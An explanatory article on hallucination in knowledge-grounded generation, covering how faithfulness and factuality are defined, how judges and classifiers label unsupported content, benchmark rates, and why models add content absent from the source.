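# Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Generation and Sequence-Level Certainty as a Signal for Reducing It

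## Generating text from a supplied source and what counts as hallucination

A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, each time estimating what is likely to come next. In knowledge-grounded generation, the model also receives a source, such as an encyclopedia passage or a table, and its response should be based on that source. Responses often include content that the source doesn't support or that contradicts it, which researchers call hallucination. One proposed remedy is to score the model's certainty about a whole response, keep the response if the score is high, and replace or withhold it if the score is low. Judging that remedy requires a clear description of the task and a fixed definition of "hallucination", a term that researchers define in conflicting ways.

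### Replying from a passage

Dialogue is a clear example of the task. For *Wizard of Wikipedia*, Dinan, Roller and colleagues (2018) paired crowdworkers for conversations on 1,365 topics, including Gouda cheese and Arnold Schwarzenegger. One worker, the apprentice, played a curious learner. Only the other, the wizard, saw Wikipedia passages retrieved for the topic and the latest turns. The wizard selected the sentence most relevant to the intended reply and wrote the reply from it. Wizards who found nothing useful could mark that they had used no sentence, and the instructions warned them against simply parroting the text. The team collected 22,311 dialogues and trained models to take the wizard's place.

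The model receives the conversation so far and a piece of knowledge, and its reply has to fit both. A reply can be free of hallucination and still answer the user poorly, as in an example from the guidelines for human raters in *PICK* (Wilie, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The source is one sentence stating that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, Mississippi, and moved to Memphis, Tennessee, with his family when he was 13. The user has expressed a wish to tour Presley's home and asked which of his songs the assistant likes best. The sample reply repeats the birthplace and the move. The source supports every word of it, but the guidelines rate it only "somewhat relevant" because it ignores the question about songs. They also rate it as partly conveying the source because it leaves out the family.

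Other tasks use the same arrangement. In summarization the source is a document, in table-to-text generation a table, and in translation a sentence in another language. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system first searches for passages relevant to a user's question and then gives them to the model as its source. Sources vary widely in length. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the selected source averages 27 words in *Wizard of Wikipedia* and 271 words in TopicalChat, another dialogue collection, in which workers chatted using news articles, Reddit and Wikipedia. RAG inputs can contain several long passages.

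According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), the term entered this literature through machine translation, where small changes to an input sentence could produce a translation unrelated to the input. Researchers in table-to-text generation and summarization adopted the term and still identified hallucinations by comparing the output with the input. Later, as people asked models questions without supplying a source, many authors began calling any fluent but false statement a hallucination, which causes much of the present confusion.

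### Support and truth

The older definition is more precise. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) count a summary as hallucinated if it contains any span of words that the input document does not support. Paraphrases of the document and inferences from it do not count as hallucinations. For example, the Presley sentence implies that he spent his early childhood outside Tennessee, so a reply that includes this is not a hallucination, even though the phrase does not appear in the source.

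Faithfulness is the property of a response whose content the source supports in full. Factuality is truth about the world, whatever the source contains. Four replies to the Presley user show that one can hold without the other:

| Reply | Relation to the source sentence | True of Presley? |
|---|---|---|
| "He was born in Tupelo and moved to Memphis at 13." | supported | yes |
| "He was born in Memphis." | contradicted | no |
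| "He was born in 1935." | neither supported nor contradicted | yes |
| "He was born in 1940." | neither supported nor contradicted | no |

The table has no example that is faithful to the source but false, because the Presley sentence is correct. If that sentence had misprinted Tupelo as Tulsa, "He was born in Tulsa" would be such an example, and the correct answer, Tupelo, would contradict the source.

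The birth year comes from the model's parametric knowledge, the usual name for what a model can state from training alone, without the source. Any response mixes parametric knowledge with information from the source, and the text doesn't show which words came from which.

The source must support the whole response. "He was born in Tupelo in 1935" fails if the source supports the place but not the year, and a long answer fails if it contains one unsupported clause. Replies such as "I don't know about that" contain nothing to support. Dziri and colleagues put these in a separate category, *generic*, reasoning that admitting ignorance does less harm than inventing a fact. The category matters for any method that claims to reduce hallucination, since a system could score well by becoming vague.

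Annotators can also sort failures by type. Annotators for *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) labeled sentences mainly as "Supported", "Contradicted" or "Not Mentioned", the same division as in the table's middle column. For RAG, *RAGTruth* (2024) further divides contradictions into evident conflicts, which are plain errors such as a wrong name or number, and subtle conflicts, which swap in a term with different implications, as if a reply said Presley's family *fled* to Memphis. In a pilot study, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate unsupported, contradicting and off-topic replies, but they found the boundaries too hard to define and annotate and merged all three.

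The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination have shifted. For Maynez and colleagues (2020), an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document and an extrinsic one adds material from outside it. One of their test articles names Sadiq Khan as a likely rival for mayor of London. A summary that called him a former mayor contained an intrinsic hallucination, and one that added the year 2016, which the article doesn't mention, contained an extrinsic one. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) instead defines an intrinsic hallucination as content inconsistent with the input, including content the input doesn't support, and an extrinsic one as content inconsistent with the model's training data. Presley's birth year, added to a reply, is therefore extrinsic under Maynez and colleagues' definition but intrinsic under that of *HalluLens*. Detection results for "intrinsic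 hallucination" are not comparable without checking which definition each study uses.

### Whether a true addition is a hallucination

Authors disagree about the third reply in the table. Dziri and colleagues count a response as not attributable if it contains any information that the evidence does not verify, even if that information is true. *CORTEX* (2026), which presents a detector of unsupported tokens in RAG, illustrates the reason with enterprise customer support, where the company expects answers only from its own documents and even plausible advice from elsewhere is a risk. A reader who has only the passage also cannot tell whether 1935 or 1940 is correct.

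Bang and colleagues add a methodological reason. Judging truth requires an authority outside the model, and people may disagree about which one to use, whereas the input and the training data are fixed and can be compared with the output. For example, if a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, its answer is out of date but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. If a supplied document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place *according to the document*, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document.

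The opposing view began with summarization. Maynez and colleagues point out that a good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and they accept additions that "lead to better summaries" and agree with the document and background knowledge. Human writers routinely make such additions. For example, the journalist's own summary of the mayoral article also contained the year 2016. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the unsupported content in machine summaries was true and could provide useful background. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also accepts that such additions may improve a summary.

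In *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) go further and reserve "hallucination" in RAG for factual errors. They argue that retrieved passages may be wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, so a correct statement should not count as a hallucination merely because the search failed to find a passage that supports it. A user who asks when Presley was born doesn't care whether the search returned the date.

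The tolerant rule requires somebody to find out which additions are true. The summary that correctly supplied "2016" also included an invented Conservative politician called Zac Goldwin, and Maynez and colleagues, studying the models of 2020, judged over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample to be erroneous. Current models recall far more, so the share of true additions has very likely risen, but the source still can't be used to identify them.

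Liu and colleagues try to settle the disagreement over what counts as hallucination by making explicit what a response is checked against. Suppose the supplied passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and the model, asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would call that a hallucination and a question-answering researcher would not, because they check the reply against different things. The proposed definition therefore requires an evaluator to specify a reference world W (what counts as true for the task), a view V (which part of W the model can see) and a conflict policy P (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Given these, a function labels each claim c in a response to input x as true, false or unknown. The response contains a hallucination if and only if at least one of its claims is false.

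In the Presley example, the definition clearly classifies contradictions of the source, but not additions to it. "He was born in Memphis" is false whether W is the source sentence or the real world. If W is the real world, the birth year 1935 is true and 1940 is false. If W is only the source sentence, both years are unknown, and Liu and colleagues hold that an evaluator should mark unknown claims as unknown rather than automatically treat them as hallucinations. An invented birth year then isn't labeled a hallucination, which is an odd result for anyone who supplied a source to prevent inventions.

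Which definition to use depends on what the user wants the source for. *CORTEX* acknowledges that suppressing everything the references lack would restrict an open-ended assistant too much. The strict sense is more revealing for a study of certainty. A model can state correctly and with high certainty that Presley was born in 1935, even when the passage it was given contains no date. Such cases test whether certainty indicates support from the source. From here on, hallucination therefore means content that the source contradicts or does not support, even if that content is true.

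### Token probabilities and decoding

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Let x be the input, here the conversation together with the source. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; the program adds one token to the response and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole response y, made of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, is the product of the steps:

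p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, x)

or, in short, the product over t of p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x). Take the reply "Born in Tupelo", treat each word as one token, and suppose the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. The reply then has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. If "Memphis" had probability 0.1 in the last position, "Born in Memphis" would come to 0.045, an eighth as much. The source enters the formula only as part of x. No factor measures support as such, and a token may be probable because the passage contains it or because training made it familiar.

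A decoding method is the rule that turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, which does not always produce the most probable response. Suppose "He" opens a reply with probability 0.6 and its best continuation has probability 0.5, while "Presley" has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding starts with "He" and produces a response with probability 0.30, although the best response starting with "Presley" has probability 0.36. Beam search makes such misses less likely by keeping several partial responses at each step. With a beam of two, the program extends both partial responses, ranks all the extensions by their total probability so far, keeps the best two, and repeats until both end.

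Sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, then draw the next token at random in proportion to its probability. Suppose that after "moved to" the model gives Memphis 0.60, Tennessee 0.20 and Nashville 0.10, and spreads the remaining 0.10 thinly over all other tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of tokens. With k = 3 it keeps the three place names and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, giving about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, so one draw in nine gives Nashville. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.5 it keeps only Memphis. If the top three probabilities were 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20, the same p would keep two tokens, so the number kept depends on how concentrated the probabilities are.

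Beam search and sampling can both produce several candidate responses to one input. Wilie and colleagues found that such candidates often include some that are more faithful than the one the decoding method ranks first. In *Sequence-Level Certainty Reduces Hallucination in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proposed choosing among the candidates by certainty. They tested the idea with beam search, top-k sampling and a combination of nucleus and top-k sampling.

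### Entailment models and AUROC

An entailment model is a classifier that takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the second follows from the first. It usually assigns probabilities to three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. With the Presley sentence as premise, a good model should label "He moved to Memphis at 13" as entailment, "He was born in Memphis" as contradiction and "He was born in 1935" as neutral. The order of the texts matters because "born in Tupelo, Mississippi" entails "born in Mississippi", but not the reverse.

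Researchers use these classifiers to check whether a source supports a response, with the source as premise and the response as hypothesis. They also use them to check whether two sampled responses agree in meaning, with one response as premise and the other as hypothesis, and without using the source. Wan and colleagues estimate one of their certainty scores this second way. The neutral label is hard to handle when checking support. Dziri and colleagues, adapting standard entailment classifiers to dialogue, mapped neutral to their generic category, which would put the birth-year reply in the same category as "I don't know about that". They observe that the usual training data for such classifiers concentrate on direct contradictions, while unsupported replies are often only unverifiable.

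The last tool, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well a score separates hallucinated from faithful responses. The score can come from an uncertainty estimator, which is any method that gives a response or a query a number for how unsure the model is. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) describes AUROC as the probability that an error receives higher uncertainty than a non-error. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

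Suppose two hallucinated responses have uncertainties of 0.8 and 0.4, and three faithful ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This gives six pairs of one hallucinated and one faithful response. The response at 0.8 is above all three faithful ones, and the response at 0.4 is above two of them, so the hallucinated response ranks higher in five of the six pairs and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half a pair. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score wouldn't change it. For the same reason, a good AUROC doesn't show how a system will behave at a particular cut-off. In this example, withholding everything above 0.5 would stop one hallucinated response but let the other through, and would also withhold a faithful one.

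## How unsupported content is measured and how often it occurs

Computing an AUROC requires labeling every response as hallucinated or faithful, and the labels cannot come from the certainty score under test. People can label responses by comparing each one with its source, but this is slow and expensive, so most studies use either a small classifier trained for the purpose or a general language model prompted to act as a judge. Both make many errors. In one comparison below, the measured hallucination rate for the same set of responses ranges from 6% to 18% depending on which judge labeled them.

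### Marking by hand

The annotators of *RAGTruth* compared each response with its source and marked the spans of text that the source contradicted or did not support. For example, if the source did not give 1935 as the year of birth, they would have marked the year in the reply "He was born in Tupelo in 1935". A response with at least one marked span counts as hallucinated. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, describe RAGTruth's three tasks: summarizing an article, answering a question from retrieved passages, and writing an overview of a business from structured Yelp data. The responses come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, which are all now old models.

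FaithBench, a later dataset, has 75 articles, each summarized by ten models. Its annotators also graded the content they marked. *Unwanted* content is contradicted or unsupported. *Benign* content is missing from the article but supported by world knowledge, like Presley's true birth year. *Questionable* covers unclear cases. Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators chose, which yields 396 Unwanted summaries, 84 Benign, 67 Questionable and 203 consistent with the article. The hallucination rate is 53% if only the Unwanted summaries count, and 64% if the Benign ones count too, as the strict definition requires. Both figures are far above ordinary rates because the articles were chosen from those on which automatic detectors disagreed.

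Hand labels contain errors too. FaithBench annotators often disagreed, especially about Benign and Questionable content, and Tamber and colleagues found that some annotations were wrong. A program whose output differs from these labels is therefore not always wrong.

### Trained classifiers

The most widely used classifier is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, a company that sells retrieval-augmented generation software. HHEM scores how well a source supports a response, from 0 (poor support) to 1. Vectara's public leaderboard counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated. The company keeps most details of the training confidential, but the data for the open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, included part of *RAGTruth*. The open version has 110 million parameters, far fewer than a modern language model, and needs little enough compute to run on thousands of summaries.

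FaithCritic does the same for dialogue, labeling a reply as hallucinated or not based on a passage of knowledge. Its training data come from FaithDial, a version of *Wizard of Wikipedia* in which annotators rewrote replies that went beyond the passage. Wan and colleagues used FaithCritic to label responses in their 2023 tests of certainty. It was trained on short replies to very short sources, so good accuracy on such data would be weak evidence that it can check a summary of a long report.

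Other classifiers can be much less accurate on one dataset than on another. The usual measure is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of hallucinated responses that the classifier catches and the share of faithful responses that it passes. Guessing at random gives 50%, and so does passing every response. Tamber and colleagues tested classifiers, as well as language models prompted to detect hallucinations, on four hand-labeled sets of summaries. One set, AggreFact, contains summaries from systems that predate ChatGPT, such as BART and PEGASUS. The other three contain summaries by chat models, and one of them, TofuEval, contains summaries of meetings.

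| Labeler (balanced accuracy, %) | AggreFact | RAGTruth summaries | TofuEval meetings | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-1.0-Open | 78.9 | 53.4 | 56.5 | 50.5 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, step-by-step prompt | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini-high, FACTS prompt | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

The first version of HHEM does fairly well on AggreFact, where it nearly matches GPT-4o, but it scores close to chance on every set written by newer models. Its successor does better on all three of those sets, though only slightly on FaithBench, and it still reaches only 64% on *RAGTruth* summaries, despite having trained on data from the same collection. HHEM-2.1-Open and GPT-4o with the step-by-step prompt were among the detectors whose disagreements determined which articles went into FaithBench, which may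 have lowered their scores on it.

A classifier's results also depend on how it is applied. When Tamber and colleagues checked each claim in a summary separately, HHEM-2.1-Open's score rose from 53% to 67% on FaithBench but fell from 69% to 61% on TofuEval. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* reports that the model beat GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 at detecting hallucinations. On whole summaries, the open version scores about ten points lower on average than the later GPT-4o and o3-mini-high.

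### Language models as judges

A judge is a general model instructed to check a response against its source. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of FACTS Grounding, a Google benchmark that uses two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. Human writers composed requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens in fields such as finance, medicine and law, with an instruction to answer only from the document. The model under test writes a long answer, and each judge labels it accurate only if the document supports every claim that needs grounding. The score is the percentage of answers each judge labels accurate, averaged across the two judges, after a correction for evasive answers.

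That correction addresses the vagueness problem raised in defining hallucination. A model asked for the main reasons a company's revenue fell could reply that the company had faced challenges. The document supports this answer, but it tells the user nothing. The same two judges therefore check whether each answer addresses the request, and they count it as inaccurate if it doesn't, even if the document supports every word.

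Cheng and colleagues compared possible judges with human ratings of 320 responses. The measure was macro-F1, which averages a score for finding grounded responses and a score for finding ungrounded ones, so that the larger group doesn't dominate. The two chosen judges got about 65 out of 100. The published precision and recall make it possible to reconstruct the counts behind that number. Human raters found 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded:

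| Judge | Ungrounded responses caught | Grounded responses wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33 of 68 | 42 of 252 |
| GPT-5 | 46 of 68 | 69 of 252 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more than half of the ungrounded responses. GPT-5 caught two thirds of them but rejected over a quarter of the grounded ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human raters on 76% of responses, and GPT-5 on 72%. Accepting every response would have produced higher agreement, 79%, but caught no ungrounded responses. The judges' errors also lower the overall score. Human raters accepted 79% of these responses, while the average of the two judges is 70%.

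FaithJudge, which Tamber and colleagues developed at Vectara and the University of Waterloo, helps the judge check a summary by giving it other models' annotated summaries of the same article. The annotations include the spans that people marked, the relevant parts of the source and the grade of each span. In the test on FaithBench, the judge received nine annotated summaries of an article and labeled the tenth. Balanced accuracy for o3-mini-high rose to 84%, from 69% with the FACTS prompt and no examples. It flagged 322 of the 396 Unwanted summaries and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Combining several judges by majority vote did no better on this test.

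The examples bring FaithJudge closer to human labels on the other tasks too, with balanced accuracy of about 85% on each of the three *RAGTruth* tasks. But it works only for articles people have already annotated, so it can rank models on a fixed test set but can't check answers about new documents. It also does poorly on true additions, passing 50 of the 84 Benign summaries as consistent.

Different judges give very different totals even when they label the same examples. Tamber and colleagues had three models label the same responses to 511 sources. Of the responses written by o3-mini-high, Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled 29 (6%) as hallucinated, o3-mini-high itself labeled 64 (13%) and Llama 4 Maverick labeled 94 (18%). The ranking of the models that wrote the responses varied less than the totals, and all three judges, including Llama 4 Maverick itself, ranked Llama 4 Maverick last.

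### How label errors affect a test of certainty

Suppose a researcher wants to show that choosing the most certain of several responses reduces hallucination. Let h be the true share of hallucinated responses, s the share of those that the labeler catches, and c the share of faithful responses that it passes. The measured rate m combines the hallucinations caught with the false alarms:

m = s × h + (1 − c) × (1 − h)

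On the human-rated sample, the GPT-5 judge has s = 0.68 and c = 0.73. If those values held elsewhere, the judge would flag about 31% of responses from a model that hallucinated in 10% of them, and most of those flags would be false alarms.

Comparing two methods removes the constant part of this error but shrinks the difference between them. If the true rates are h₁ and h₂, then

m₁ − m₂ = (s + c − 1) × (h₁ − h₂)

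Balanced accuracy is (s + c)/2, so the factor in front equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. If a method truly cuts hallucination from 30% to 20%, a labeler with 84% balanced accuracy would show a cut of 6.8 points. HHEM-2.1-Open, with 64% on *RAGTruth* summaries, would show 2.9 points, and HHEM-1.0-Open, with 53%, would show 0.7, which a test of ordinary size could easily miss. Random label errors pull an AUROC toward 0.5 in the same way.

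This calculation assumes that s and c are the same for both methods. Choosing responses by certainty could easily break that assumption, because it changes the kind of response selected. If a confident reply adds Presley's true birth year, a labeler that tends to pass true additions, as FaithJudge does, would label it faithful. Certainty would then appear to track support by the source when it actually tracked the model's general knowledge. Also, if the most certain responses copy more from the source and the classifier often rejects paraphrases, the measured rate of unsupported content will fall even if support has not improved.

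If an entailment model measures certainty by comparing sampled responses, and a classifier with similar training labels hallucinations, both may misread the same phrases. The certainty score and the label would then agree with each other more than either agrees with a human reader. A reported reduction in hallucination is more convincing if people have labeled a sample of the responses from each method, or if the reduction appears with two different kinds of labeler.

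### Rates on the leaderboards

The rates below date from 2025 or earlier and don't cover the newest models, so they are better evidence of how the benchmarks differ than of how often those models hallucinate.

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the FACTS suite, which includes version 2 of the grounding benchmark, on December 9, 2025. In Cheng and colleagues' results, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, with 74.2% of its answers judged accurate. Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%) came next, too close to rank because each score has a margin of error of about two points. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1%, Grok 4 54.7%, GPT-5.1 50.0% and o3 36.2%. The remaining answers include evasive answers and the judges' false alarms as well as real hallucinations, so their share is not a hallucination rate.

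Vectara relaunched its leaderboard in late 2025. The company gives each model more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and asks it to summarize each one in at most a fifth of the article's length, using only the article and making no inferences. The commercial version of HHEM scores the summaries. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's was 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%.

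On the FaithJudge ranking, which Tamber and colleagues published earlier in 2025, an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest overall hallucination rate of twelve models, at 7.6%. GPT-4o had a rate of 15.9%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 16.1% and Llama 3.1 8B 28.4%. Rates varied widely between tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro hallucinated on 18 of 72 FaithBench articles but on only 1 of 139 questions with retrieved passages. Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated in 77 of the 150 business overviews it wrote from structured data.

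GPT-5 fails on 30% of the FACTS requests and on more than 10% of the Vectara articles, and Gemini 3 Pro ranks near the top on FACTS but outside the top 25 on Vectara. Much of the difference between these failure rates comes from what each benchmark counts. Vectara leaves refusals out of its rate and reports the share of articles answered separately, whereas FACTS counts an unhelpful answer as a failure. FaithJudge also counts invalid responses as hallucinated, and it excludes *RAGTruth* sources on which none of the original models hallucinated, which leaves the harder ones.

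Longer responses are more likely to fail because a single unsupported claim makes the whole response count as unsupported. If each claim had a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with 5 claims would fail about 5% of the time and an answer with 50 claims about 39% of the time. FACTS requires long answers, while Vectara caps the length of its summaries. Vectara also found higher rates for longer articles and for complex texts, such as a technical manual for an electronic device. Models probably make more errors on such material, but HHEM may too, and the leaderboard cannot distinguish the models' errors from HHEM's.

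The choice of judge can change scores across a whole leaderboard. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced FACTS Grounding in December 2024 with 1,719 examples and three judges, and an experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash led with 83.6%. Version 2 uses the same prompts with new judges and revised judging instructions, and its best model, from a later generation, scored more than nine points lower. Models are unlikely to have become that much worse at using a document in a year.

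The choice of labeler affects how models rank as well as their measured hallucination rates. Tamber and colleagues ranked the ten FaithBench models by their human-marked hallucinations, then counted how many pairs of models other rankings put in the opposite order. Of the 45 pairs, FaithJudge reversed 6 and Vectara's older HHEM leaderboard reversed 16. FaithJudge agreed more closely partly because it labeled the same summaries as the annotators, while the older leaderboard covered many more articles.

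### Whether reasoning models do worse

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The report that they are less faithful when summarizing a source comes mainly from Vectara, whose older leaderboard of 1,000 articles included several models with and without reasoning. Vectara's *Why does DeepSeek R1 hallucinate so much* compares four pairs:

| Without reasoning | Rate | With reasoning | Rate |
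|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 3.0% | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | o1 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 1.3% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (experimental) | 1.8% |

The first two gaps are more than 100 articles each, far too large to be chance. The last two are about nine and five articles, which chance could explain. The relaunched leaderboard shows a similar pattern. Vectara lists GPT-5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite leads. But those models differ from Flash-Lite in much more than reasoning, and a single classifier produced all the labels.

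Results from other labelers differ. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a reasoning model, leads both the FaithJudge ranking and FACTS Grounding v2. On FaithJudge, o3-mini-high has a lower hallucination rate than GPT-4o (12.5% against 15.9%), although it was also the judge. The FACTS results of Cheng and colleagues are mixed even within one company's models: GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, scored 45.6%, well below GPT-5 but above the reasoning models o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%). Reasoning models as a group are therefore not less faithful to a source, though DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ clearly were on Vectara's test.

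Testing the same model with and without reasoning would give a cleaner comparison. The University of Hong Kong published such scores for avoiding unfaithful content, where 100 is best. Claude 4 Opus scored 92 with reasoning and 96 without, and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 84 with reasoning and 88 without. The scores of the twelve highest-ranked models are all multiples of four, which suggests that the test is so small that a single item could account for each of these gaps.

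## Why models add content that the source does not contain

Models add unsupported content for several reasons, and more than one can contribute to the same response. Some models were trained on responses in which people went beyond the source, and they learned to do the same. A model may also use what it learned in training instead of what is in the passage. The source may lack the answer, and training may reward guessing more than saying "I don't know." Random sampling may also pick an improbable word. These causes don't all affect certainty in the same way, and a certainty score can catch a hallucination only if its cause also lowers the model's certainty.

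### Training replies that go beyond the source

The people who wrote the replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* often added content that was not in the passages they were given. In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) asked two linguists to compare 200 of its training replies with the knowledge supplied for each. The linguists found unsupported content in 62% of the replies, with 42.3% mixing supported and unsupported content and 19.7% containing only unsupported content. Crowdworkers who checked 4,000 replies found unsupported content in 74.4%. The linguists also found it in 66.5% of the replies they checked from CMU-DoG, a collection of conversations about films, and 63.9% of those from TopicalChat, another dialogue collection.

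Many of these replies contain no false fact. The linguists counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences as unsupported, and these made up 51% to 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the collection. In one conversation, the apprentice would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks, and asks whether the wizard surfs. The passage only defines surfing, but the wizard replies, "I absolutely love to surf." This reply is natural between two people, but a model trained to imitate it will also claim to surf.

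The team then trained three models on each collection, and the same linguists labeled 200 test replies from each model. GPT-2 is a general language model, DoHA processes the document and the conversation separately, and CTRL uses special tokens that steer it toward replies the document supports.

| Replies with unsupported content (%) | *Wizard of Wikipedia* | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
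| Human writers | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2's rates are 15 to 19 points higher than the human writers'. The comparison is not exact, because the human figures come from training conversations and the models' from test conversations, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance. CTRL did better than the human writers only on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, where 42% of its replies were supported by the source passage but did not respond to the user, often because they copied large chunks of the passage.

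If the training replies cause models to add unsupported content, correcting them should help. *FaithDial* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) corrected the replies in 5,649 *Wizard of Wikipedia* conversations. Workers edited 84.7% of the wizard's replies, replacing unsupported content with content from the passage, which they had to paraphrase rather than copy. If the passage didn't answer the question, the new reply had to say so and offer something relevant from the passage. In one edited conversation about surfing, the wizard explains that it is a bot and can't surf, then describes how surfers ride a wave. Workers also changed the apprentice's next turn when an edit made it incoherent. New annotators judged 94.4% of a sample of 500 edited replies faithful, compared with 20.9% of the replies in the original collection.

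Training on the edited replies made models much more faithful. Human raters found hallucinations in 55.8% of replies from T5, an older Google model, when it was trained on the original conversations, and in 23.2% when it was trained on FaithDial, even though FaithDial is smaller. The original replies therefore caused many of T5's hallucinations, but far from all of them. The fall was larger when measured with the FaithCritic classifier, from 46.5% to 4.3%. However, FaithCritic was trained with hallucinated original replies as negative examples and edited replies among the positive ones, so its scores may partly reflect the style of the edits rather than whether the passage supports the reply. The same concern applies to the 2023 tests of certainty by Wan and colleagues, which relied on FaithCritic.

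Training on the original conversations does not teach a model to be less certain when it adds content from outside the passage, because the training replies usually added such content. The model may still be uncertain about which content to add. The human writers claimed many different hobbies, so sampled replies could name different hobbies even if nearly all of them began with "I love". This cause matters most for systems trained specifically on such dialogues, because general-purpose assistants learn from much broader data.

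### Parametric knowledge competing with the source

Most current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. Each token has a vector of numbers, and every layer adds to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, including those of the source. A feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token's vector separately. Researchers have found that FFNs store much of what a model learned in training, so roughly speaking, the model draws on the source through attention and on its training through FFNs.

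Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) used this separation in *ReDeEP* to study Llama 2 7B on *RAGTruth*. For each attention head, they took the 10% of source tokens that received the most attention and measured how closely their vectors matched the new token's vector. For each FFN, they measured how much it changed the model's probabilities for the next token. In 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, this match was closer on average in faithful responses than in hallucinated ones, and FFNs in the later layers changed the probabilities more in hallucinated responses. Sun and colleagues conclude that these FFNs add too much recalled information, while the model loses information that the heads had copied from the source. In the Presley example, a head might copy "Tupelo" from the passage, and a later FFN might then raise the probability of "Memphis", the city people most associate with him.

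They also intervened in the model by adding noise to the attention of the heads that copy text and by amplifying the later FFNs. Both changes reduced the probability of faithful responses more than the same changes to other heads and FFNs did. This shows that the components matter for producing faithful text, but not that they malfunction in ordinary hallucinations. *ParamMute* (2025) provides some of the missing evidence by showing that suppressing FFN layers that are unusually active in unfaithful responses makes those responses less probable.

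Sun and colleagues combined their two measures into a detector with an AUROC of 0.73 on Llama 2 7B's *RAGTruth* responses. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested it on each task separately and got 0.64 for question answering, 0.58 for summaries and 0.40, worse than chance, for business overviews. The combined figure is higher because 86% of the overviews contained hallucinations, against about half of the other responses, so any score that is higher for overviews than for other tasks will appear to detect hallucinations. A rule that flags every overview and nothing else reaches 0.71. Much of the detector's apparent success may therefore come from distinguishing overviews from the other tasks, which weakens the evidence that the two measures reveal the cause of hallucination.

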